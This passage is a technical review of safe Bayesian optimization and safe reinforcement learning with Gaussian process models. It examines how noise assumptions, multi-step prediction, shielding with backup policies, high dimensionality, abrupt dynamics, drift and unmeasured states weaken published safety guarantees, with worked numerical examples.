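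*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* proposes a different method for parameter tuning. It notes that noise in network delays, radar and lidar can have heavy tails, and that the noise in tuning real machines often depends on the chosen parameters. The method requires a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. In each round, the algorithm draws many artificial errors, called scenarios, and uses the largest as a limit on the real error. It combines the limits from all rounds into β, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the tails.

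Suppose the real error is allowed to exceed the limit with probability 0.1. The chance that none of the m scenarios falls in the most extreme 10% of errors is 0.9ᵐ, so the algorithm increases m until this chance is small enough. With the paper's settings, it needs 71 scenarios in the first round and 171 in the two-hundredth.

In one experiment the noise was a Student's t variable multiplied by a fifth of the parameter's size, so it was heavy-tailed and grew with the parameter's size. SafeOpt with a standard sub-Gaussian band ran an unsafe setting, while the scenario method explored more cautiously and stayed safe. In another experiment, with small, evenly spread noise, the two methods performed about equally well. The scenario method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm, assuming normal noise, and none of the 200 trials was unsafe.

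The standard method's violation is weak evidence about heavy tails, because its R was set to 0.00001 in the experiment. At a parameter value of 0.5, the real noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than 10,000 times as large. The band would have been far too narrow even if noise of that size had been normal. The scenario method, by contrast, had access to the true noise distribution. The experiment clearly shows the effect of understating the noise, but a fair test of heavy tails would need a realistic R for the standard method.

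The paper's guarantee is also weaker than its wording suggests. Its main theorem states that every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, and the experiments set ν to 0.1. But ν limits the failure probability of each measurement separately. If ten independent measurements each stay within their limits with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For 200 measurements, it is practically zero. The proof ensures that the number of scenarios is sufficient in all rounds simultaneously, but it does not add up the chances, across measurements, that the real errors exceed their limits.

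In practice the method should do much better than 35%. A new error exceeds the largest of 71 scenarios only one time in 72 on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in the first ten rounds is about 10%. Even then, the band may still hold, because β depends on the sum of the squared limits and most real errors are well below their limits. To support a claim about all 200 trials, the user could divide the 0.1 equally among them, giving each 0.0005. The last round would then need about 36,000 scenarios instead of 171, which still takes little computation, and the band would be wider.

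### Errors that repeat

Averaging readings removes noise only if the errors differ from one reading to the next. A badly calibrated sensor may be wrong by the same amount every time, and one that warms up may drift. Suppose a fifth of the noise variance of 0.25 comes from an offset that stays the same throughout the run. The table shows how this affects the rigorous band at x = 0 when the true function is k(x, 0), the overall noise scale is correct, and δ = 0.01.

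| Readings at x = 0 | Half-width of the band | Chance that it misses f(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.47 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 71% |

The band keeps shrinking as if the errors were independent, but the offset, which has a standard deviation of 0.22, never averages out, so more data make the guarantee worse. Repeated readings at the seed would not reveal the problem, since they all contain the same offset.

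Teutsch and colleagues extend their sub-Gaussian band to correlated errors whose correlations the user can bound from above. They also assume that the average error is known, so an engineer would have to remove a constant offset by calibration or treat it as a random quantity with a stated variance.

If the size of the errors is limited, the guarantee needs no assumption about their distribution or independence. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) notes that normally distributed noise is often unrealistic in safety-critical systems, and uses a known limit to derive tighter bands. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires only a limit on the total noise energy, which in the simplest case is the sum of the squared errors. The tight band that Lahr and colleagues published in 2026 also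 works with a separate limit on the error in each reading, and covers biased and even adversarial errors. They derive it by finding how low the function could be, given the readings and the limits.

In the running example, suppose the function's norm is at most 1 and no error exceeds 0.3. The reading of 1 then implies that f(0) is at least 0.7, and the lowest possible value of f(0.5) is 0.28. The setting x = 0.5 therefore passes, although the lower end of the computable sub-Gaussian band there was −1.38. Repeating the same reading does not narrow the band based on the error limit, so a constant offset cannot make it invalid as long as the total error stays within 0.3. But the result depends on that limit being small. If the errors could reach 1.5, which is three standard deviations of the noisier sensor, the lower bound at x = 0.5 would be −0.85, hardly better than the −1 that holds without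 any data.

An engineer who suspects drift may want to discard old readings. According to the 2026 paper by Lahr and colleagues, the usual probabilistic bands are then no longer guaranteed to hold, because their proofs cover only data sets that grow. The band for bounded errors remains valid for any subset of the data.

### Learning from noisy states and acting on them

When the sensor measures the system's state, one measurement error can enter the training data three times. Goodall trains the GP to predict the difference between successive measured states from the current measured state and the action. The error in one state measurement enters one target with a plus sign, the next target with a minus sign, and the input paired with that second target. Standard GP regression assumes exact inputs and independent target errors, so these data violate both assumptions.

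The resulting model can make an unstable system look stable. Suppose a system's distance from its target grows by 10% at every step, and an engineer records many one-step trials from starting distances with a standard deviation of 1. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-fit straight line predicts that the next reading will be 0.88 times the present one. This factor is too low because a large reading often includes a large error, which does not carry over to the next step.

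This line predicts the next reading correctly on average, but it is a badly wrong description of the dynamics because it shows decay where the state actually grows. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the error, and the error increases when a method chains its predictions over several steps. In this example, the line shows decay instead of growth once the sensor error's standard deviation exceeds about a third of the spread of the states. Safe exploration makes this more likely because it starts close to the target, where the spread is small.

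In *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, McHutchon and Rasmussen (2011) convert input errors into extra output noise. If the function has slope s near an input, an input error of size v changes the output by about sv, so the method adds s² times the input noise variance to the output noise variance. The GP then gives less weight to data from regions where the function is steep. *Model Reference Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) likewise treats state noise as input noise when it learns a controller from 3,000 experiments.

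The conversion works only if the function is nearly straight over the range of the input error. Suppose the safety value is 0.5 nearly everywhere but falls to −0.5 at x = 0, in a bell-shaped dip of width 0.2. If the true positions behind readings of "x = 0" scatter with a standard deviation of 0.4, the safety values recorded there average 0.05. Because this average is positive, x = 0 looks safe, and averaging more readings doesn't reveal the dip.

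Goodall's method also accounts for sensor error when the agent acts. Before allowing the learned policy's action, it predicts where the system could go, starting from a normal distribution centred on the measured state, with the sensor's known variance. If the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the allowed risk per step is 0.0001, the reading must be at least 3.7 standard deviations, or 0.37 metres, inside the safety limit. If the assumed variance were four times too small, this margin would shrink to 0.19 metres, and the real risk of already being outside the limit would be about 3%, assuming no earlier readings help to locate the system.

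The theorem behind the method assumes that the trained GP is well calibrated, but does not prove that a GP trained on noisy states will be. The backup policy acts on the same noisy measurements, so Goodall also needs the strong assumption that this policy keeps the system inside its safe region for every possible sequence of sensor errors. But Goodall models those errors as normally distributed, so they can be arbitrarily large. With a linear backup controller, the error in the command grows in proportion to the sensor error, so the assumption can hold strictly only if the actuators are too weak to drive the system out of the region.

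## Predicting several steps ahead with a learned model

A GP dynamics model predicts a single time step, but judging whether an action is safe usually requires predicting further ahead. For example, a car in the middle of its lane may already be going too fast for the next bend. Predicting several steps by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next input can give the wrong set of future states, even if the confidence band holds at every state and action.

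One reason is that only the first input is exact. Let f be the true dynamics under a fixed controller, m the model's mean, and b the most by which m can be wrong at any state. Write eₖ for the distance between the true state xₖ and the predicted state x̂ₖ after k steps. If L is a Lipschitz constant of f, then

eₖ₊₁ = |f(xₖ) − m(x̂ₖ)| ≤ |f(xₖ) − f(x̂ₖ)| + |f(x̂ₖ) − m(x̂ₖ)| ≤ L eₖ + b

If the starting state is exact, the error after k steps is therefore at most b(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). The table gives this limit in metres for a model whose one-step error never exceeds a centimetre.

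| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 1.1, the prediction can be off by 11.6 metres after 50 steps. L depends on the controller as well as the system, so feedback that pulls the state back toward a planned path can reduce L, sometimes below 1.

The other reason is that the system follows the same unknown function at every step, so the model's errors are correlated. Suppose a drone drifts by the same unknown amount in every step, and the GP's estimate of that amount has a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. After 100 steps, the error in the drone's predicted position is 100 times as large, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A method that treats the errors as independent adds their variances instead, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres. It would therefore put the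 risk of crossing a limit 0.37 metres away at 0.01%, when the actual risk is about 35%.

Assuming the worst at every step avoids this mistake but can overestimate the uncertainty. Suppose a system jumps to the opposite side of its target at every step, and the model's prediction of each jump is off by the same amount, at most 0.03 metres. The error from one step then cancels in the next, so the predicted position is never off by more than 0.03 metres. A method that assumes the error can differ at each step has to allow for a total error of 3 metres after 100 steps.

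The main approaches differ in how they treat this repeated error.

| Approach | Model error in successive steps | Guarantee for the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | Independent | None without further assumptions |
| Outer ellipsoids | Worst case at each step separately | Every later state is safe, with high probability |
| Lyapunov region | Needs only one step at a time | The state never leaves the region, with high probability |
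| Sampled functions | Same function throughout | A safe trajectory or a limited expected cost, with high probability |

### Moment matching

PILCO, the method of Deisenroth and colleagues, describes each future state by a normal distribution. It predicts one step as follows.

1. Combine the distribution of the state with the controller to get a joint normal distribution of state and action. For a linear controller this calculation is exact.
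2. Average the GP's prediction over that distribution to get the mean and variance of the change in state.
3. Add the change to the state, allowing for the correlation between the two, and treat the result as normal, whatever its real shape.

The variance in step 2 is the sum of two parts: the GP's variance averaged over the possible inputs, and the variance of its mean across them. If the running example's GP were a dynamics model, it would predict a change of 0.874 with a standard deviation of 0.478 at an input of exactly 0.5. If the input is instead normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two parts are 0.316 and 0.035, and the prediction becomes 0.801 with a standard deviation of 0.593.

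For a squared exponential kernel and a normally distributed input, these formulas give the exact mean and variance of the GP's prediction. They are fast because they need no samples. But they do not give the shape of the distribution, and safety depends on its tails. Suppose a pole on a moving cart stays within about 0.1 units of upright 99% of the time, but in the other 1% it passes a tipping point and ends up 1 unit away. A normal distribution with the same mean (0.01) and standard deviation (0.11) puts only 0.01% of its probability beyond 0.42, while the true figure is 1%.

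Step 3 also adds new model variance at every time step, as if the system followed a different function each time. In the drone example, moment matching would therefore give 0.1 metres instead of 1.

Polymenakos and colleagues use PILCO's predicted distributions to calculate the probability that a trajectory is safe. Goodall notes that their approach covers only a few simple classes of policy, such as linear controllers, and gives no rigorous guarantee. The probability is still useful for rejecting policies that the model predicts to be dangerous.

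### Ellipsoids and a way back

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues make a broader objection to GP methods that limit an approximate probability of violation. These methods often work in practice, but they typically cover only a finite horizon and ignore approximation errors. Koller and colleagues instead use outer approximations, which may be too large but never too small.

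Their method is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short sequence of actions at every step and carries out only the first. The system is deterministic, and its dynamics are a known prior model plus an unknown error, which the GP learns. For each plan, the method encloses all the states that the band allows after one step in an ellipsoid. It then encloses all the states the system could reach from that ellipsoid in another one, and repeats this for each later step. All the ellipsoids must lie within the limits, and the last must lie inside a terminal safe set, from which a backup controller keeps the system within its limits forever.

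The terminal set allows a plan of limited length to keep the system safe indefinitely. After the first action, the planner looks for a new plan that also ends in the terminal set. If it finds none, the controller follows the rest of the old plan to the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over. A safe action is therefore always available as long as the true dynamics stay within the band. The allowed failure probability δ applies to the whole run.

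Koller and colleagues also plan a second trajectory, which aims for good performance and uses an approximate prediction that takes less computation. The two plans share their first action, so the system takes that action only if the cautious plan includes a way back from it. A poor approximation in the performance plan can therefore make the controller less effective without making it unsafe.

The drawback is that the ellipsoids grow quickly. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, applied an earlier version of the method to a simulated car changing lanes, with time steps of 0.06 seconds. The ellipsoids grew exponentially and were extremely conservative within 14 steps (less than a second). Beyond that they became too large to compute, although the whole manoeuvre took 51 steps. If the planner cannot certify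 any useful manoeuvre, the car remains safe but stays in the terminal set.

### Regions that need only one step

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) avoid long predictions by using a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. They consider the region where V is below some level c. If V falls in the next step from every state in that region, even in the worst case the confidence band allows, a system that starts in the region can never leave it. Each step takes the system to a state with a lower V, which is also in the region, so the same argument applies again.

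For example, let x be the distance from the target and let V equal x. Suppose the model predicts that the distance shrinks to 0.9x in the next step, with a band that extends 0.05x² to either side and so widens far from the target, where there are fewer data. The next distance is then at most 0.9x + 0.05x², which is less than x whenever x is below 2. The method can therefore certify the region up to 2. If more data halve the width of the band, the certified region extends to 4.

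The error doesn't accumulate because each application of the band starts from the actual state, not a predicted one. Correlation between errors doesn't matter either, since the band covers all states at once. The approach needs no sampled functions. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid. They use Lipschitz constants to determine how much V must fall at each grid point to guarantee that it also falls at the states in between.

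With probability at least 1 − δ, every trajectory that starts in the certified region stays there and approaches the target. This result assumes deterministic dynamics, because a random disturbance can raise V, especially near the target, where V has little room to fall. The engineer must also find a suitable V, and the method rejects a safe path if V rises along it for even a few steps.

### Sampling whole functions

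If a method draws complete functions from the GP and simulates the system with each one, the same function applies throughout a trajectory, as it does in reality. In the drone example, one draw would have a drift of 0.01 metres at every step and another −0.005 metres, so the spread after 100 steps would correctly be 1 metre.

A finite number of draws will almost certainly not include the true function. Prajapat and colleagues calculate how many draws are needed for at least one to be within a tolerance ζ of the true function at every input. Their proof has three steps.

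1. The probability that a random function from a zero-mean GP stays between −ζ and ζ everywhere is e^(−φ), where φ depends on the kernel and on ζ. Conditioning the GP on data can only increase the probability that a draw stays this close to the GP's mean.
2. The true function differs from the mean. Moving the target from the mean to the true function reduces the probability by a factor of at most e^(−C), where C comes from the data and the norm bound B. A single draw is therefore close enough with probability p of at least e^(−C−φ).
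3. The probability that all N draws miss is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Half of δ covers this event and the other half covers the chance that C is too small, so N must be at least ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p).

The true function is fixed in this argument and does not have to be a random draw from the GP, whereas many other sampling methods assume that the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples.

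The method then surrounds each simulated trajectory with a tube. Apart from a scaling factor, the tube's radius after k steps is (ζ + w)(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹), where w is a known limit on the disturbance. The growth factor is the same as before, but it now multiplies only the small remaining error. If ζ is 0.0001 metres and there is no disturbance, the 11.6 metres in the earlier table shrinks to 0.12 metres. The true trajectory lies in one of the tubes with probability at least 1 − δ.

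A smaller tolerance requires many more draws. The number grows exponentially with a power of 1/ζ for Matérn kernels, and faster than any fixed power of 1/ζ for the squared exponential. In the lane-change simulation, Prajapat and colleagues used 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws, with δ = 0.01. The largest number corresponds to a chance of roughly one in four million that any single draw is close enough. The predicted region became tighter each time and, with enough draws, stayed within the track for all 51 steps. A Lipschitz constant of only 1.0016 also kept the tubes narrower. They obtained it by including feedback in the prediction and choosing a suitable measure of distance. Over 51 steps, this constant multiplies the remaining error by 53, while a constant of 1.1 would multiply it by about 1,280.

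A simulated pendulum needed only 70 draws for δ = 0.001, because about one draw in ten was close enough. The controller brought the pendulum upright without violating its speed limit. As the pendulum moved, the controller discarded any function whose predictions changed more than a sufficiently close function's could. Discarding these functions makes the plan less conservative and ensures that a feasible plan remains available later.

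Both experiments depart slightly from the theorem, because Prajapat and colleagues estimated φ by counting how many random draws stayed within the tolerance. They also used 100 sampled functions to find the pendulum's terminal set. Computation time is another obstacle on a real machine, since one planning iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor and the pendulum needed a new command every 15 milliseconds.

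*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same result to train policies over many episodes. Each new policy must keep the expected total cost within a reduced budget under every sampled function. The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost on the real system then stays within the full budget in every episode, but not that every trajectory is safe.

The reduction in the budget is

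ζ · √n · T² · c / σ

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c the largest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the disturbance. It grows with the square of the horizon, not exponentially, because random disturbances make two similar models hard to tell apart. But the constants can still make the guarantee useless. With four state variables, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and σ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 gives a reduction of 200, although the total cost can never exceed 100. To get the reduction down to 1, ζ has to be 0.000005.

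The condition on the number of draws is no easier to satisfy. The paper draws its functions from the GP prior, so C is B²/2 for each state variable. With four state variables, B = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires at least 300 million draws, even before accounting for the tolerance.

The GP experiments used 30 and covered two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds each. The main runs also drew a new value at each step instead of following one function, which the paper acknowledges its theory does not cover. These runs never violated the constraint, whereas a version that applied it only to the GP's mean violated it in both tasks. The comparison is good evidence that accounting for model uncertainty helps, but the runs do not test the theorem.

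A further test compared three ways of drawing the functions. Two led to no constraint violations. The third, which drew new complete functions from the updated GP in every episode, led to small violations on the cart-pole task. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with a violation in one seed and none in the other four.

### A learned policy with a backup

Goodall combines moment matching with a backup policy. The learned policy is a neural network, and a separate GP predicts the change in each state variable. The backup policy is a linear controller with an invariant region, which the system never leaves once inside. Before each action, the method checks whether the system could recover from it.

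1. Start from the measured state, allowing for sensor error.
2. Predict the next state under the learned policy's action, then the following states under the backup policy, up to a horizon of 20 steps by default.
3. At each step, form an ellipsoid of the states within z standard deviations of the predicted mean.
4. Carry out the learned action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant region. Otherwise, let the backup policy act.

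This procedure, which Goodall calls a shield, does not require the learned policy to be safe or simple. The policy trains on short trajectories simulated by the GP, where a violation does no damage, and the shield checks the policy's actions on the real system.

The first theorem resembles the argument of Koller and colleagues. The system starts in the invariant region. At every later step, either the new check passes or the backup policy keeps following the path back found by the last successful check. If each path back fails with probability at most εₜ, then by the union bound the risk over the whole trajectory is at most the sum of the εₜ.

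A second theorem connects the check with the GP under three assumptions. The dynamics and backup policy must be Lipschitz continuous. The GP must be well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most some multiple β of its predicted uncertainty. The predicted distributions must be close enough to normal that their skewness and other higher-order terms do not matter.

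The second assumption is too weak for the conclusion. It requires only that some β exists, but the ellipsoids use z, which comes from the normal distribution and does not depend on β. If β has to be 10 for the band to hold, an ellipsoid with z = 3.72 can fail to contain the true state. The theorem also uses the variances from moment matching, so it does not account for an error that repeats at every step.

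Goodall tested the third assumption by simulating 5,000 states for each predicted step and measuring their skewness and kurtosis. Most of the listed steps passed in the cart-pole and mountain-car tasks. In the first obstacle task, 13 of 21 steps failed, including every step from the twelfth onward, and the harder obstacle tasks gave a similar result. With so many samples, even a slight departure from a normal distribution fails the test, so the failures may have little practical effect. But passing is also weak evidence for safety, because a tail with probability 0.0001 would contain, on average, only half a sample in 5,000. The test also uses the samples' own variance, so it cannot detect when moment matching predicts too small a variance. In the drone example, the true distribution is exactly normal, yet the predicted standard deviation is ten times too small. One plot does compare the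 cart-pole's ellipsoids with 50 sampled trajectories, which stay inside them.

### Results and a check of the numbers

Goodall compared the shield with other methods on nine low-dimensional tasks and a hopping robot. The low-dimensional tasks involve balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley, steering around obstacles and keeping to a speed limit. The table shows four of these tasks. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS) uses the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses no model and limits only the expected cost.

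| Task | Return, GP shield | Return, DMPS | Return, CPO | Safe episodes, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 97.4% |

At the end of training, the GP shield and DMPS had no violations in any task. The learned policy still made unsafe choices when Goodall ran it without the shield, so the shield was preventing violations. In the moving cart-pole task, staying safe meant earning only about a fifth of the return that CPO achieved. PPO-Lag, which like CPO limits expected cost, had a safety rate of zero in three of the low-dimensional tasks.

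The results average five training runs per task. With no violations among five agents, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of trained agents would have a violation in the same test. This is useful evidence that the method can work, but it is far from confirming a per-step risk of 0.0001.

Goodall states that the published safety bounds of 0.98 and 0.90 use a per-step risk of 0.00001, but that risk would give 0.998 and 0.99. The published bounds and the paper's count of 46,000 simulated trajectories both match a risk of 0.0001, which is also the default setting. The two road tasks have a published bound of 0.99, which matches neither risk at their limit of 200 steps.

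The ellipsoids are too small to contain the stated 99.99% of the probability. Goodall sets z by the rule for a single normally distributed variable, which gives 3.72 for a risk of 0.0001, although the list of settings gives 3.82. A four-dimensional ellipsoid contains only 99.2% of the probability with z = 3.72 and 99.4% with z = 3.82. Containing 99.99% would require z = 4.85.

This affects the safety check much less than it seems to, because each of the cart-pole's limits applies to only one variable. If the whole ellipsoid lies inside the upper limit on the pole's angle, the probability of exceeding that limit is at most 0.0001, however many other variables there are. The position and the angle have two limits each, so the probability of violating any of them at one predicted step is at most 0.0004, compared with a probability of 0.008 of being outside the ellipsoid. The same reasoning works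 for a convex obstacle, because a flat plane can separate it from the ellipsoid.

The prediction horizon matters more because the theorem requires a risk of at most 0.0001 for the entire way back, but the check allows that risk for each limit at each predicted step. With four limits and 20 steps, the union bound gives 0.008 for a single check, and 200 such checks would leave no guarantee. The real risk should be much lower, since most predicted states are far from most limits. To get the stated bound, a user could divide the allowed risk among the limits and steps, which would raise z from 3.72 to about 4.7.

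The tasks do not always meet the theorem's assumptions about the backup policy. In the road task, the speed limit is 0.01, and the invariant region includes every speed up to that limit. According to the published equations, the backup policy reduces a speed of 0.01 by only 0.00014 in one step, while a disturbance can increase it by 0.001. The speed can therefore exceed the limit under the backup policy, even when starting inside the invariant region. A stronger controller could prevent this, since full braking reduces the speed by 0.002.

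The obstacle tasks have a similar problem. Their backup policy brings a moving point to rest but does not correct its position, so disturbances keep moving it slightly. In the first task, the point would typically drift by a tenth of the obstacle's width over 180 steps. The theorem requires the invariant region to lie inside the safe region, but the paper uses the full state space, which includes the obstacle. The tests ended without violations, but this result does not follow from the theorem.

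The backup policies also require considerable prior knowledge. Goodall calculated them from the equations of each benchmark system. An engineer with an unknown machine would not have those equations, so they would need to get a controller and an invariant region from another source and show that the controller keeps the real machine inside that region.

Speed is a further limitation. In a timing test on the cart-pole with 1,000 data points, a 20-step analytic check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for a check with 5,000 simulated trajectories. Even 1.7 seconds is long for a real cart-pole, which needs many commands per second.

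### Violations before calibration

Goodall plots the safety rate over time without giving the number of violations, and attributes those early in training to a GP that was not yet well calibrated. If the fitted length-scales are too long at this stage, the ellipsoids are too small, and the shield may allow actions from which the backup policy cannot recover.

The theorem assumes calibration, so these violations do not contradict it, but they do conflict with the paper's broader claim that the method allows unrestricted exploration without compromising safety. The guarantee is missing early in training, when the agent has the least information about the system. Perfect safety at the end of training is of little use if an early failure would destroy the machine.

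Other methods avoid this period by starting with more data. Prajapat and colleagues gave their GPs 45 exact measurements for the car and 36 for the pendulum, spread evenly over the operating range. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cart-pole task started with an existing data set. Somebody has to collect such data safely, and an even grid over the operating range may include states that are dangerous to visit.

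Koller and colleagues collect the first data with the backup controller, which keeps the system safe even when the model is badly wrong. An engineer could do the same with Goodall's shield, and let the learned policy act only after the GP's predictions had matched enough new measurements. The comparison should cover predictions over the full recovery horizon, because small one-step errors can accumulate into a large one. It should also be repeated as the agent moves away from the backup policy's target. The backup policy mostly visits states near that target, so a GP that predicts those states well may still be overconfident about the states the learned policy tries to reach.

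## Why complex environments strain the guarantee

The running example has one input and a smooth function that never changes. A real machine may have many state variables, behave differently the moment it touches something, wear out, depend on a quantity that no sensor measures, or produce more data than an exact GP can process. Each of these complications causes a different problem for the guarantee.

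### Many dimensions

Suppose the running example has 11 inputs instead of one, such as 11 controller gains, each with a length-scale of 1 and a range from −3 to 3. After a reading at the seed, the values half a unit away along two different axes are almost independent under the GP. Finding that one gain can be increased safely therefore gives almost no information about the other ten.

With β = 4.72 and L = 1, SafeOpt certified every setting within 0.52 of the seed as safe after its first reading. The table shows what share of the range this region covers as the number of inputs grows, and the number of points in a grid with 100 points per axis.

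| Inputs | Share of the range certified | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 100 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 10⁸ |
| 11 | 0.0000000004% | 10²² |

The size of the grid matters because SafeOpt compares every candidate with the threshold, and the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues also checks states on a grid. A computer that checks a million points per second would need 100 seconds for the four-input grid and about 300 million years for the eleven-input grid.

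More dimensions also widen the band. The multiplier β grows with the square root of the information gain γ, which measures how much one can learn about the function from n readings. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs, γ grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(d+1). For a Matérn kernel, it grows roughly as n^(d/(2ν+d)), where ν sets how smooth the functions are. The table uses ν = 5/2, a common choice, and omits constants.

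| Inputs | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (ln n)² | n^0.17 |
| 4 | (ln n)⁵ | n^0.44 |
| 11 | (ln n)¹² | n^0.69 |

For the squared exponential, the bound on γ eventually grows more slowly than any power of n, because it is a power of a logarithm. With 11 inputs, however, (ln n)¹² stays above n until n reaches about 10²⁰. For smaller n, the only useful limit is that each reading adds at most ½ ln(1 + 1/λ) to γ, which is 2.31 in the running example.

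With one input, 1,000 readings spread evenly over the range overlap so much that γ is only a little over 30, and β is about 10. With 11 inputs, 1,000 random settings are so far apart that nearly every reading adds the full 2.31 to γ, which reaches about 2,300, and β is 69. A single reading of 1 at a new setting then gives a lower bound of −5.9, and it would take about 50 readings at that setting to bring the bound above zero. As early as the sixteenth well-separated trial, a single reading of 1 is no longer enough to certify even the setting that produced it.

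An algorithm that uses valid bounds may therefore stop expanding its safe set, or never start. Fiedler and colleagues warn that such bounds can completely prevent exploration, even when the engineer knows everything needed to calculate them.

A safe set that has stopped growing causes no violations, but it is of little use to an engineer who wants a better controller. Lowering β until the algorithm starts exploring again removes the guarantee, and the settings newly certified as safe are the ones that the original, valid confidence band had rejected.

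### Sudden changes

When a walking robot's foot hits the floor, its velocity changes within milliseconds. A safety value can fall just as abruptly, for example when a slightly higher gain makes a gripper drop its load.

Suppose the safety value falls by 1 over a width of 0.01. With a length-scale of 1, a function can change over that distance by at most 0.01 times its norm, so the norm must be at least 100. A drop ten times as steep requires a norm of at least 1,000, and no finite norm allows a jump. If the engineer sets the norm bound B to 3, the steep drop makes that bound false, and the drop is also where the danger lies. If B is 100, the confidence band at the seed extends more than 10 units below the mean, so SafeOpt cannot certify any new points.

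A GP cannot predict a sudden drop in the true value from readings taken before the drop, because those readings would be the same without it. Suppose the readings at x = 0 and x = 0.4 are both 1. The GP then predicts 0.94 at x = 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Even the rigorous band with B = 1 has a lower end of 0.11 there, so the setting passes the safety check. If the true value drops to −1 at x = 0.5, the next trial may violate the constraint.

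A length-scale of 0.01 would allow such a drop with a norm only slightly above 1. But each reading would then be informative only within about 0.01 of its setting, so covering the range from −3 to 3 would take hundreds of readings with one input and over 100 billion with four. A kernel can use a short length-scale near the cliff and a longer one elsewhere, but the engineer has to know where the cliff is.

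Published tests provide little evidence of how well GP bands work when a system makes contact with its surroundings. Of the systems that Goodall tested, only the hopping robot touches anything as it moves. The theorems in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assume dynamics with a bounded RKHS norm, but the papers' test tasks include robots that walk, push boxes or bump into movable vases. Both papers use neural networks for these tasks, so the results are evidence about the algorithms but don't test a GP's band.

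### Dynamics that drift

The confidence band describes one fixed function. If the function changes, old readings no longer reflect how the machine behaves, but they still narrow the band.

Suppose wear lowers the safety value at the seed by 0.01 per trial, from 1 to 0 after 100 trials, and the engineer runs the seed in every trial. The GP averages all the readings, so after 100 trials its mean is about 0.5 and the lower end of the rigorous band is 0.44, although the true value is 0. SafeOpt's basic form does worse because it keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated, which is about 0.79 here.

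The engineer can detect this kind of drift. After about 56 trials, the upper end of the new band falls below the stored lower bound of 0.79, so no value satisfies both bounds. This can happen only if an assumption has failed or the readings were very improbable. The true value is still about 0.44 when this happens, so there is time to stop. But the check works only at settings that the algorithm keeps revisiting.

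Another remedy is to give the GP time as an extra input, so that old readings count for less. If the length-scale for time is 100 trials, a reading from 50 trials ago is half a length-scale away. The GP then predicts 0.874 with a standard deviation of 0.478, as at x = 0.5 in the running example, and with β = 2 even the seed fails the check. The safe set shrinks whenever the agent stops renewing its readings, and it may become empty. The agent then needs a backup policy, which wear may also have affected.

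A study by As and colleagues tested a single abrupt change. Their agent explored a simulated navigation task for 300,000 steps before the motor gearing or floor damping changed. Their method adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost and uses an optimizer that keeps the policy away from the cost limit. Versions without these two features did not always adapt safely. The experiment used a neural network model. A single change is easier to handle than continuing wear, because the new data all describe the same system.

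### States that no sensor measures

Two situations can look identical to the agent but develop differently. For instance, a car's braking distance depends on whether the road is wet, but the car may have no sensor for this. A GP without this input treats the difference in braking distance as noise.

Suppose a braking rule stops the car 0.8 metres before an obstacle on a dry road but 0.4 metres too late on a wet one, and half of all recorded drives were on wet roads. The average margin is 0.2 metres, and each result differs from it by 0.6 metres. If the engineer correctly sets R to 0.6 and the weather varies independently between drives, the theorem applies to the average margin. A few hundred readings are enough to bring the lower end of the band above zero, so the certificate is mathematically correct even though the car hits the obstacle on every wet road.

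The definition of safety is mistaken here because the theorem models the deviation as measurement error, when it is a real difference in what happened. The engineer has to either treat the deviation as a disturbance that counts toward ε or find an input that distinguishes the two cases.

Recent measurements can sometimes supply that input. If the wheels slipped a moment ago, the road is probably wet. But a history of three measurements triples the number of state inputs, which brings back the problems of dimension. Wendl and colleagues' agent receives three successive 64-by-64-pixel grayscale images of a cart and pole, a total of 12,288 numbers, and a pretrained neural network compresses them before the agent learns the dynamics. As and colleagues use a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. Either approach may recover the hidden state, but a confidence band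 on the compressed state is valid only if the compression keeps everything relevant to safety, and neither paper proves that it does.

### More data than an exact model can use

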